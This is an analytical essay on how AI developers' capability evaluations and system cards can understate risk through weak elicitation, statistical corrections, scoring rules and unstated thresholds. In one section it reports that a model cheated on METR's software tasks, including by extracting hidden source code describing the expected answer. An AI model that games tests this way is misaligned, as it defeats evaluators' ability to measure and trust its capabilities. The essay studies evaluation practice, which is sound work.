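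More tokens don't help on every task. AISI found no further gains beyond the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets improved scores on an offensive security benchmark but not meaningfully on a defensive one. AISI also notes that results from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. They may therefore help less with a written laboratory plan, which the model can't test.

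### Outside evaluators and disclosure

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a third party with a better agent program or more computing power can exceed a developer's own results. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. This shows how much a developer could miss. To measure how much a particular developer has missed, an outside team would have to repeat the developer's tests on the same model with stronger elicitation, much as Google did with Meta's benchmark.

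Outside evaluators may not be able to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly before release. Some told Axios they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one rate-limited connection. Developers grant access voluntarily, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said testers "have to stay on their good side". If an outside team reports a null result after a few days of restricted access, its elicitation may have been weaker than the developer's.

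Readers can judge whether weak elicitation lowered a score only if the report describes the elicitation. AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations disclosed their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice was inconsistent. For chemical and biological tests, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers and other evaluators published varying amounts of detail, or withheld results they considered too sensitive. According to the report, it is unclear whether these tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

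Developers' safety policies can be vague about elicitation too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy a score of 50% for justifying its methods. The developer promised to use prompting, retraining and tools to avoid underestimating a model, but the policy didn't explain why these would match a real attacker's efforts.

Academic papers have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions is a claim about one test configuration. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring developers to report uplift, but an uplift figure would be hard to interpret without the elicitation conditions.

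Secrecy about elicitation methods is sometimes justified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A working jailbreak is an obvious example. But publishing the token limit, the number of attempts and the refusal rate would greatly help readers interpret a null result while giving an attacker little help.

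### How much elicitation is enough

A developer can fairly object that elicitation has no natural stopping point. Barnett and Thiergart write that no principled method can establish whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. Someone can always suggest another tool or a longer run, so a critic who demands maximal elicitation can reject any null result.

The number of tokens needed for further gains also rises quickly. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three points require another 10 million, and the three after that another 20 million.

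At current budgets, cost is a weak excuse for poor elicitation in automated tests. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so ten attempts at each of 100 similar tasks would cost about $10,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Studies with people are much more expensive. RAND's 12 main teams had up to 2,880 hours of work between them, and repeating the study with a better agent program would take up to 2,880 more.

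Strong elicitation can also overstate what real users achieve. Few novices will build a custom agent, and an attacker who makes twenty attempts against a live network may alert its owner after the second. A high score may even come from a mistake in the benchmark, as the easy flaw in Meta's memory tests shows. These are good reasons to report results for ordinary users too, but weaker reasons to omit the strongest results, since one skilled person can build an agent program and share it with thousands of others.

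Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators testing for misuse need to be better than potential attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which doesn't require finding everything a model could ever do. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government with its own experts and computing power. A developer could therefore state which attackers its elicitation is meant to match and limit its claim to those attackers. If it plans to release the model's weights, it needs a stronger test, because it can't withdraw the model when someone later finds a better elicitation method.

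One way to choose a budget is to use Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. An evaluator who stops raising the budget before the cost reaches its minimum has probably stopped too soon. If the model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and the developer would need a positive control instead.

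A developer's marketing also provides a practical standard for elicitation, because it shows how much the developer can do when it wants a high score. If a developer advertises a coding score obtained with a well-tuned agent, a large budget and several attempts, but tests the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a simple agent and one attempt, it should explain the difference.

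## Comparison groups, corrections and scoring rules

After a test, researchers must decide how to score the answers, which groups to compare and how large a difference must be to count. These choices can turn a visible difference into a null result, even if the elicitation was strong and nobody altered any data.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, making four groups of 25. Everyone worked on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

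OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult people found each task. An outside expert scored accuracy from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and another expert checked the scores. On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

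Refusals may partly explain why the students gained less. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard model. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

OpenAI qualifies the null result in footnote C, where it concedes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and therefore had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI doesn't specify whether the difference is for the experts, the students or both, and the footnote has no p-value.

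### Correcting for many tests

If a model has no effect on any of the outcomes tested, 50 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 50 tests needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 50 × 0.001 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

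OpenAI applied this correction to one-sided t-tests, which compare group averages, for every metric, task and cohort. It doesn't give the number of tests, but five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50. For a one-sided test at the 0.001 level, the cut-off rises from 1.645 to 3.09 standard errors. With 25 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is then

(3.09 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 1.11 standard deviations.

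The table shows how quickly the correction reduces power in a study of this size.

| Tests covered by the correction | Required p-value | Minimum detectable effect | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 standard deviations | 80% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 standard deviations | 56% |
| 25 | 0.002 | 1.05 standard deviations | 34% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 standard deviations | 27% |

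OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per group to get back to 80% power for an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. It acknowledged that its sample could detect "only very large effect sizes", and explained that cost, time and security had limited the numbers. The security concern was that every participant learns something about making biological threats.

Researchers have good reasons to correct for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unadjusted comparisons among the threats to a trial's validity and gives the example of 12 outcomes tested in four subgroups. If the AI had no effect, those 48 tests would produce two or three significant results on average.

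Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI's study did not need the correction. The correction, he said, is for researchers who try many comparisons without a prior hypothesis and report the one that worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that people with a language model answer more accurately, and could have tested it once. Marcus called the outcome the opposite of p-hacking, because the correction had hidden a result that should count as significant.

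He is right about the main question, which is whether GPT-4 improves accuracy overall. Timing the participants as well doesn't weaken OpenAI's evidence that it does. A correction makes sense for claims about individual tasks, such as that GPT-4 helps with acquisition but not with release. OpenAI could have named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, tested it at the 5% level, and corrected only the other tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, since strict corrections can hide real risks.

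Footnote C is still fairly weak evidence of uplift. A critic who picks total accuracy after seeing the results has also chosen among several outcomes, although accuracy was the natural choice. If the footnote refers to a one-sided test on the experts, their gain of 0.88 points must be at least 1.68 standard errors, or roughly half a standard deviation. At its widest, the 95% confidence interval would then run from slightly below zero to almost two points. Two points on a ten-point scale is more than mild, so the data don't support the conclusion of "at most a mild uplift".

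### Counting only the high scores

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. It reasoned that only a 10 means someone has completed the step, but that scores close to 10 are concerning too. This is a sensible measure, because someone who improves from 2 to 3 is still far from a working weapon. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of these differences was significant either.

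On the formulation task, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached 8, compared with four of the 25 with it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase and found it shocking that OpenAI had not discussed it. But if the five successful experts had been equally likely to end up in either group, at least four of them would have been in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time. With one success in the internet-only group, the GPT-4 group would have needed six for a significant result (one-sided p = 0.049). If the correction for 50 tests also applied, it would have needed eleven. (These figures come from Fisher's exact test. OpenAI used Barnard's, which is usually a little more sensitive.)

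A cut-off also discards information, because someone who improves from 3 to 7 counts the same as someone who doesn't improve at all. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, 4% of people reach 8 without a model, and the model raises everyone's score by one standard deviation, so that about 23% reach 8. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided comparison of average scores would detect this improvement about 97% of the time, but a comparison of how many people reach 8 would detect it about 49% of the time.

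OpenAI also reported other cut-offs, which makes it harder to hide an effect by choosing a convenient one. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8, and too few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks for a useful comparison. When OpenAI counted the tasks each expert passed at a cut-off of 7 or 8, the effects were moderately large but still nonsignificant.

Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coin flips all come up tails only once in 32 times, so he considered this pattern significant in itself. The coin-flip comparison overstates the evidence, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the better biologists were by chance in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task.

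### Weighing OpenAI's choices

OpenAI probably did not set out to hide an effect, and Marcus himself guessed that the correction was inadvertent. Several of its choices made a significant result more likely, including one-sided tests and an unrestricted model for experts. It also disqualified anyone in the internet-only groups who used generative AI, even the AI features built into search engines.

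OpenAI wrote that when a test concerns a model's risk, false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives, and that many statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives. But it then used one of those methods and presented the result as its main finding. According to Marcus, Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk, without mentioning the doubts in the footnote.

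Marcus could make his case only because OpenAI had published the footnote and the counts at each cut-off. OpenAI also made its raw data available. Walsh identified the correction as the critics' core objection, and nobody could have raised it if OpenAI had reported only that the gain was "not significant". Judging developers by how many flaws outsiders find in their reports would therefore penalise the more open ones.

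### Control groups that already use AI

OpenAI's ban on generative AI in the control groups was fairly easy to enforce because sessions lasted five hours and a proctor watched the experts' screens. Such bans are harder to enforce in longer studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a browser can use a chatbot.

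Such cheating lowers the measured uplift, much as refusals do. If a model raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses an equally good one, the expected difference between the groups is 15 points. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring what they use, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that rule-breakers can admit it and the researchers can exclude their data.

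A developer may also deliberately give the control group an existing AI model, which is reasonable if the question is whether releasing the new model would add to the danger. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one achieves little. But when each new model becomes the next baseline, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without anyone noticing, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

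For example, suppose 10% of novices pass a test without AI, and each of six successive models raises the pass rate by five points, until it reaches 40%. If the developer compares each model with the previous one, using 100 people per group, each comparison has less than a 30% chance of being significant at the one-sided 5% level. A comparison between the sixth model and no AI would almost certainly be significant. A developer can compare a new model with both the older model and no AI by adding a group without AI, although this means recruiting more people.

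The choice of comparison can also exaggerate uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study that Amazon ran with outside weapons experts. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and some of them wrote a plan with only a search engine on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. The researchers measured the model's help with revision by comparing the two versions. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may simply have come from the extra time. (For plans written from scratch, the study did have a proper control group.)

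### Dividing one harm among many categories

Drug regulators have long known that the way researchers sort harms into categories can hide them. The FDA's guidance to drug companies gives the example of swelling. If a company records swollen feet, swollen limbs and general swelling as separate side effects, each may look rare, and the overall pattern of fluid retention can go unnoticed.

Suppose one group takes a drug and an equally large group takes a placebo. Each of the three kinds of swelling affects five patients on the drug and one on the placebo, and no patient has more than one kind. A separate test of each kind gives a two-sided p of 0.22, while a test of the combined totals, 15 against three, gives p = 0.008. If the company also applies a Bonferroni correction to the three separate tests, the harm becomes even harder to detect.

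Merging categories can hide a harm too. The guidance warns that a count of constipation cases might include toxic megacolon, a rare and dangerous condition that would be lost among the mild cases. A bland label can also hide a harm, such as "emotional lability" for suicidal thoughts. The guidance therefore recommends that, when possible, companies decide how to group side effects before they see the data.

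Splitting often happens without any intent to hide a harm. Investigators describe the same complaint in different words, so stomach pain alone can end up under half a dozen terms, as an FDA presentation on the agency's standard groupings shows. An FDA official told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that companies weren't really trying to divide the signal, but they weren't putting it together either, because that wasn't their job.

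OpenAI's separate tests for five tasks had the same weakness. A person's average over several tasks varies less than a score on one task, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of a five-task average is about a third smaller. The same gain in points is then 1.5 times as large in standard deviations, which makes it easier to detect.

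Amazon's study of its own model reached separate verdicts for the four kinds of weapon and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon published this result even though it was unwelcome. Separate verdicts make sense because help with a radioactive device calls for different safeguards from help with a virus, and an overall average could hide a danger confined to one kind of weapon. However, Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is both large enough to matter and statistically significant. Under that rule, testing fewer people makes a model less likely to cross the threshold, so the lack of confirmed uplift for the other three kinds of weapon doesn't show that the model is harmless there.

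### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test can detect a decline as well as an improvement. At the 5% level, it allows 2.5% for each direction, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors. This makes the minimum detectable effect about 13% larger, unless the study adds about 27% more participants to keep its power. The same increase applies to the number of prompts in Kaur's comparison of harm rates.

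A one-sided test is the natural choice to find out whether a model makes people more dangerous. But two-sided tests are conventional in much of science, so a developer can use one without attracting suspicion. Any improvement with a one-sided p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 then becomes nonsignificant.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can also help someone who wants a significant result. When Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the second replication of their voter turnout experiment, their simplest analysis gave p = 0.036 with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given 0.072. They had reasonable grounds for the one-sided test, since their original finding predicted the direction and a textbook co-written by one of the replicators recommends one-sided tests for such cases. Researchers can avoid this argument by stating the direction and the cut-off before they collect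 any data.

### Errors, cheating and the score

A scoring rule can also hide how much the AI helped participants. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same category, since failing early would prevent later success. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing.

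The choice of scoring rule matters most when a model helps with the later steps. Suppose participants get each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time, and a model raises that to 90% for the last five steps. If every correct step earns a point, the average score rises from 7 to 8. If scoring stops at the first mistake, it rises only from 2.3 to 2.6. The stricter rule better reflects what someone working alone could achieve, but a real attacker could get the early steps from another source or learn from a failed attempt.

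Evaluators of AI agents have to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When METR counted those runs as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

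If a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on four, its success rate is 40%, 67% or 80%, depending on whether the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, leaves it out or counts it as success. Leaving it out can skew the result because the model may cheat mostly on the hardest tasks. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

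Cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR's standard rule errs toward low scores, which is sensible when the worry is exaggerating a model's ability but not when it is understating a danger. In a test of hacking skill, some forms of cheating are close to the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

The rule also affects comparisons between models. NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model broke an explicit instruction. It also cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more. If that holds widely, counting cheating as failure lowers the scores of the most capable models most, and evaluators become more likely to find no significant increase. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the figure of 11.3 hours puts Sol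 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A system card that gave only that figure would be accurate but very misleading.

METR published all three estimates, although OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

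### False failures to replicate

The dispute over whether the words "being a voter" raise turnout shows how many different results one dataset can produce. The main analysis in the second replication, by the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues, covered 3,078 people. They had specified 120 control variables, including whether each person had voted in 15 earlier elections. Their software dropped 25 of the variables as redundant, leaving 95.

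An experiment with random assignment needs few control variables, if any. Many of the 95 control variables here were closely related, which made the estimate unstable. Bryan and colleagues found that 232 participants had an unduly large influence on the estimate, and that none did when the analysis used only a few control variables.

They then used specification-curve analysis, which runs every analysis a reasonable researcher might choose and reports all the results. Of the 270 analyses, 137 showed a significant effect. To see how often this would happen by chance, they randomly reshuffled which participants had received which wording and reran all the analyses. Only 3.1% of 10,000 reshuffled datasets produced as many significant results.

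They also added 930 analyses that used choices the replicators had made but they themselves thought less defensible. Of the resulting 1,200 analyses, 507 were significant and 693 were not. A researcher could therefore have picked an analysis that gave the result they wanted, and reporting a few others that agreed with it as robustness checks would not have revealed the choice.

When Bryan and colleagues included only people surveyed one or two days before the election, 216 of 218 analyses were significant. The two exceptions used the replicators' full set of control variables. This agreement is less decisive than it looks because all 218 analyses used data from the same people. Bryan and colleagues also chose those two days partly because another analysis of the same data had found the effect there. They acknowledge that they could run these checks only because the replicators had made their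 data public.

In a reply to Bryan and colleagues, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected that one case is weak evidence about replications in general. He argued that bias tests have routinely found selection for significant results in original studies, but that nobody has found evidence of selection for null results in replications. The dispute over wording has continued, and Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) revisited whether such small changes have outsized effects. Bryan and colleagues demonstrated that a careful-looking analysis can produce a null result from data that mostly favor an effect, but they did not show how often this happens.

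## Unstated thresholds, expert judgement and unpublished results

Both sides of the voter turnout dispute counted a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result, though they agreed on little else. Most current system cards have no such agreed cutoff. The developer runs dozens of tests, reports the scores, and states that the model has not crossed a capability threshold, often without a significance test. Whoever interprets the scores can therefore reach a reassuring verdict without changing the data, the elicitation or the statistics.

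### What would have counted as crossing

Capability thresholds usually describe events in the world rather than test scores. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's next biological threshold was partly about raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025). No company can run that experiment. Companies instead ask models questions and give volunteers models to use, and then someone has to decide which scores correspond to the threshold.

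Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers mostly fail to explain how their test results support their conclusions about risk. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It reported results for o3 on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 was approaching the highest score the test could usefully measure, and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these results left o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

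Google DeepMind explained its assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. On cyberattacks, OpenAI cited insufficient success in professional-level Capture the Flag contests, where the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Its Deep Research model had solved 70% of these contests without internet access.

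Stein-Perlman objects that a reader can't derive the verdict from the published results. He doesn't claim to have shown that these models were dangerous, and he accepts that DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. The discussion under his post contains no official reply from any of the three companies.

A November 2026 card has the same gap but gives more detail. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for novel ones. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by giving teams of experts 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no submission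 has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. Feasibility seems the natural score to set a threshold for. If 5 out of 10 would be too high, Anthropic could announce that before it tests the next model, and nobody could suspect it of choosing the number to fit the result.

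| Model and danger | Published reason for "not crossed" | Score that would have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, biology | Only "on the cusp" of helping novices | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | No consistent or complete help at key stages | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below "thresholds of concern" | Stated for many tests, mostly without a reason |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, novel weapons | Failures of judgement, low feasibility | Not stated |
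| Claude Mythos 5.2, speed of AI research | Estimated speed-up below 2× | 2× |

### Criteria that change between cards

A developer can also state a criterion and then drop it. Anthropic wrote in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 card that it no longer considered the biology benchmark LAB-Bench a valid way to rule out danger, because the model scored too well. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic did not repeat or acknowledge this statement in the Claude 4 card.

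Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. It later gave models only one attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 65% of tasks with ten attempts and 10% with one. DeepMind made the opposite change when it recalculated a score on its AI research test to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

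Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental setup on a task for which Anthropic's threshold was 100-fold, according to the LessWrong post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, but still concluded that the model had not reached the autonomy threshold.

That can be reasonable, because many of these are rule-out tests. A rule-out test measures a skill that a dangerous model would need, so failing it is evidence of safety. Passing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since danger may require other skills too, but the developer then needs another reason to believe that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research, which "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the threshold (quoted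 in the newsletter *The Memo*, 2026). There is a risk of bias because the developer chooses the replacement evidence when it already knows how capable the model is and hopes to release it.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can do well on them and still be little use in real work. This is a fair point about benchmarks, but the commenter admitted that it doesn't explain why Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 as safe.

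### Arguments from the previous model

Several system cards from 2026 reach a verdict by comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) makes the same argument.

This is sound only if the stronger model has been shown to be safe or the weaker one gets the same safeguards. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out in 2025 that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still have them.

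The argument in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) is better. Anthropic found that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic therefore had a criterion, though stated only in words, that carried over from one card to the next. Anthropic also kept the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models.

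Verdicts reached this way are not independent. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason, so a run of clean verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks. A series of changes that each count as "modest" could also add up to a large one without any single verdict flagging it.

### A significant uplift below the threshold

Developers' verdicts have so far mostly lacked a significance test. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, Anthropic reported an uplift trial with a statistically significant result. The trial involved 33 PhD-level biologists planning work in virology and catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, and even the best plans were not fully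 viable.

This is acceptable in principle. A significance test is for detecting whether the model helps at all, while the threshold is for judging whether it helps enough to make a catastrophe substantially more likely. In a large enough trial, even a tiny uplift would be statistically significant. A developer that had to treat every significant uplift as crossing the threshold would also have a strong reason to run small trials.

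An average score can also be a poor guide to whether a plan would work. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, each group's average score is its chance of getting any one step right, and mistakes are independent. Someone with the model would then get all ten steps right 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.005% for someone without it. Nearly every plan fails in both groups, which supports the verdict. But the model makes complete success about 240 times as likely, which matters if there could be large numbers of attackers. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how the same result can support opposite conclusions.

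If the criterion is a fully viable plan, the significant result no longer counts and the verdict depends on a count of zero viable plans. If about half of the 33 biologists had the model, finding no viable plan among those 16 or 17 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The reassuring part of the result is therefore much less certain than the worrying part.

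A threshold can be impossible to cross. The biologists without the model scored 0.37, and those with it scored 1.7 times as high. A perfect score of 1 would be only 2.7 times as high, so a developer that required threefold uplift could never find it on this test. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's 2025 thresholds for its uplift experiment and its bioweapons knowledge questions "absurd".

### Asking the staff

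When automated tests stop distinguishing between models, developers can survey the people who use the models. Anthropic included an internal survey of model use in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, such a survey, of 16 people, became one of the main grounds for the verdict on autonomy. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

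The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that there was "initially a strong signal from only 11 out of 16", and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes him along with others who called the process flimsy. The word "initially" suggests that the balance of opinion changed when Anthropic followed up with respondents. METR received the survey questions and details of the follow-up in a non-public document for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

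Asking only some respondents a follow-up question can bias a survey. Suppose six of 16 researchers believe that a model has crossed the threshold, and one person in six misreads the question. On average, one of the six answers no by mistake, and between one and two of the other ten answer yes by mistake, so the first count is six or seven. If the company then asks only the people who answered yes to explain their answers, it corrects the mistaken yeses but not the mistaken no. The final count is five, one too low, even though nobody lied or gave in to pressure. Regrading plans only when too many of them pass is the same kind of one-sided checking. The company could avoid this bias by asking everyone again, or by asking an equal number from each side.

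The small number of participants is a lesser problem, because a vote among researchers doesn't settle what the model can do, and five well-informed dissenters may be right. Still, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed from the start, as many as 17% of its researchers could have disagreed.

None of this shows that the verdict on Opus 4.6 was wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't expect the model to be dangerous. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release it under the existing safeguards, but he objected that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next model.

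Staff can also exaggerate what a model does for them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times as fast.

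### A threshold with a number

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's numerical threshold for the speed of its own research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it. Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

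| Anthropic document, 2026 | Speed-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August | "less than a factor of 2" | Not met |
| Opus 5.5 card, 22 September | At least 1.5× | Not met |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | 1.88× (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Amended share prospectus, 10 November | None given | Met, based on expected future models |

When a threshold is a number, outsiders can at least argue about whether a model crossed it. METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw the private version of the August report, calculated that the report's figures implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, so the public wording was true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe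 from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that they hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it.

The interval for the speed-up in the Mythos 5.2 card runs from well below 2 to well above it. Anthropic refitted its trend 100 times, and 32 of the refits gave a speed-up of 2 or more. Mowshowitz rightly argues that a company can't rule out a factor of 2 on such evidence. But the same evidence couldn't have established a factor of 2 either, so Anthropic's verdict put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the threshold had been met.

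Even this threshold can be read in two ways. The policy, as Zinner describes it, requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its measures didn't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI alone must double the pace. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is only 1.72. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the pace. A total of 2.1 would therefore meet the threshold under the policy but not under this reading of the card.

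The word "sustained" also matters, because Anthropic had earlier described the rise in its scores as a one-time jump, which wouldn't count as sustained acceleration. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it accepted that a change of slope now fits better. This may partly be due to which models the trend includes. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

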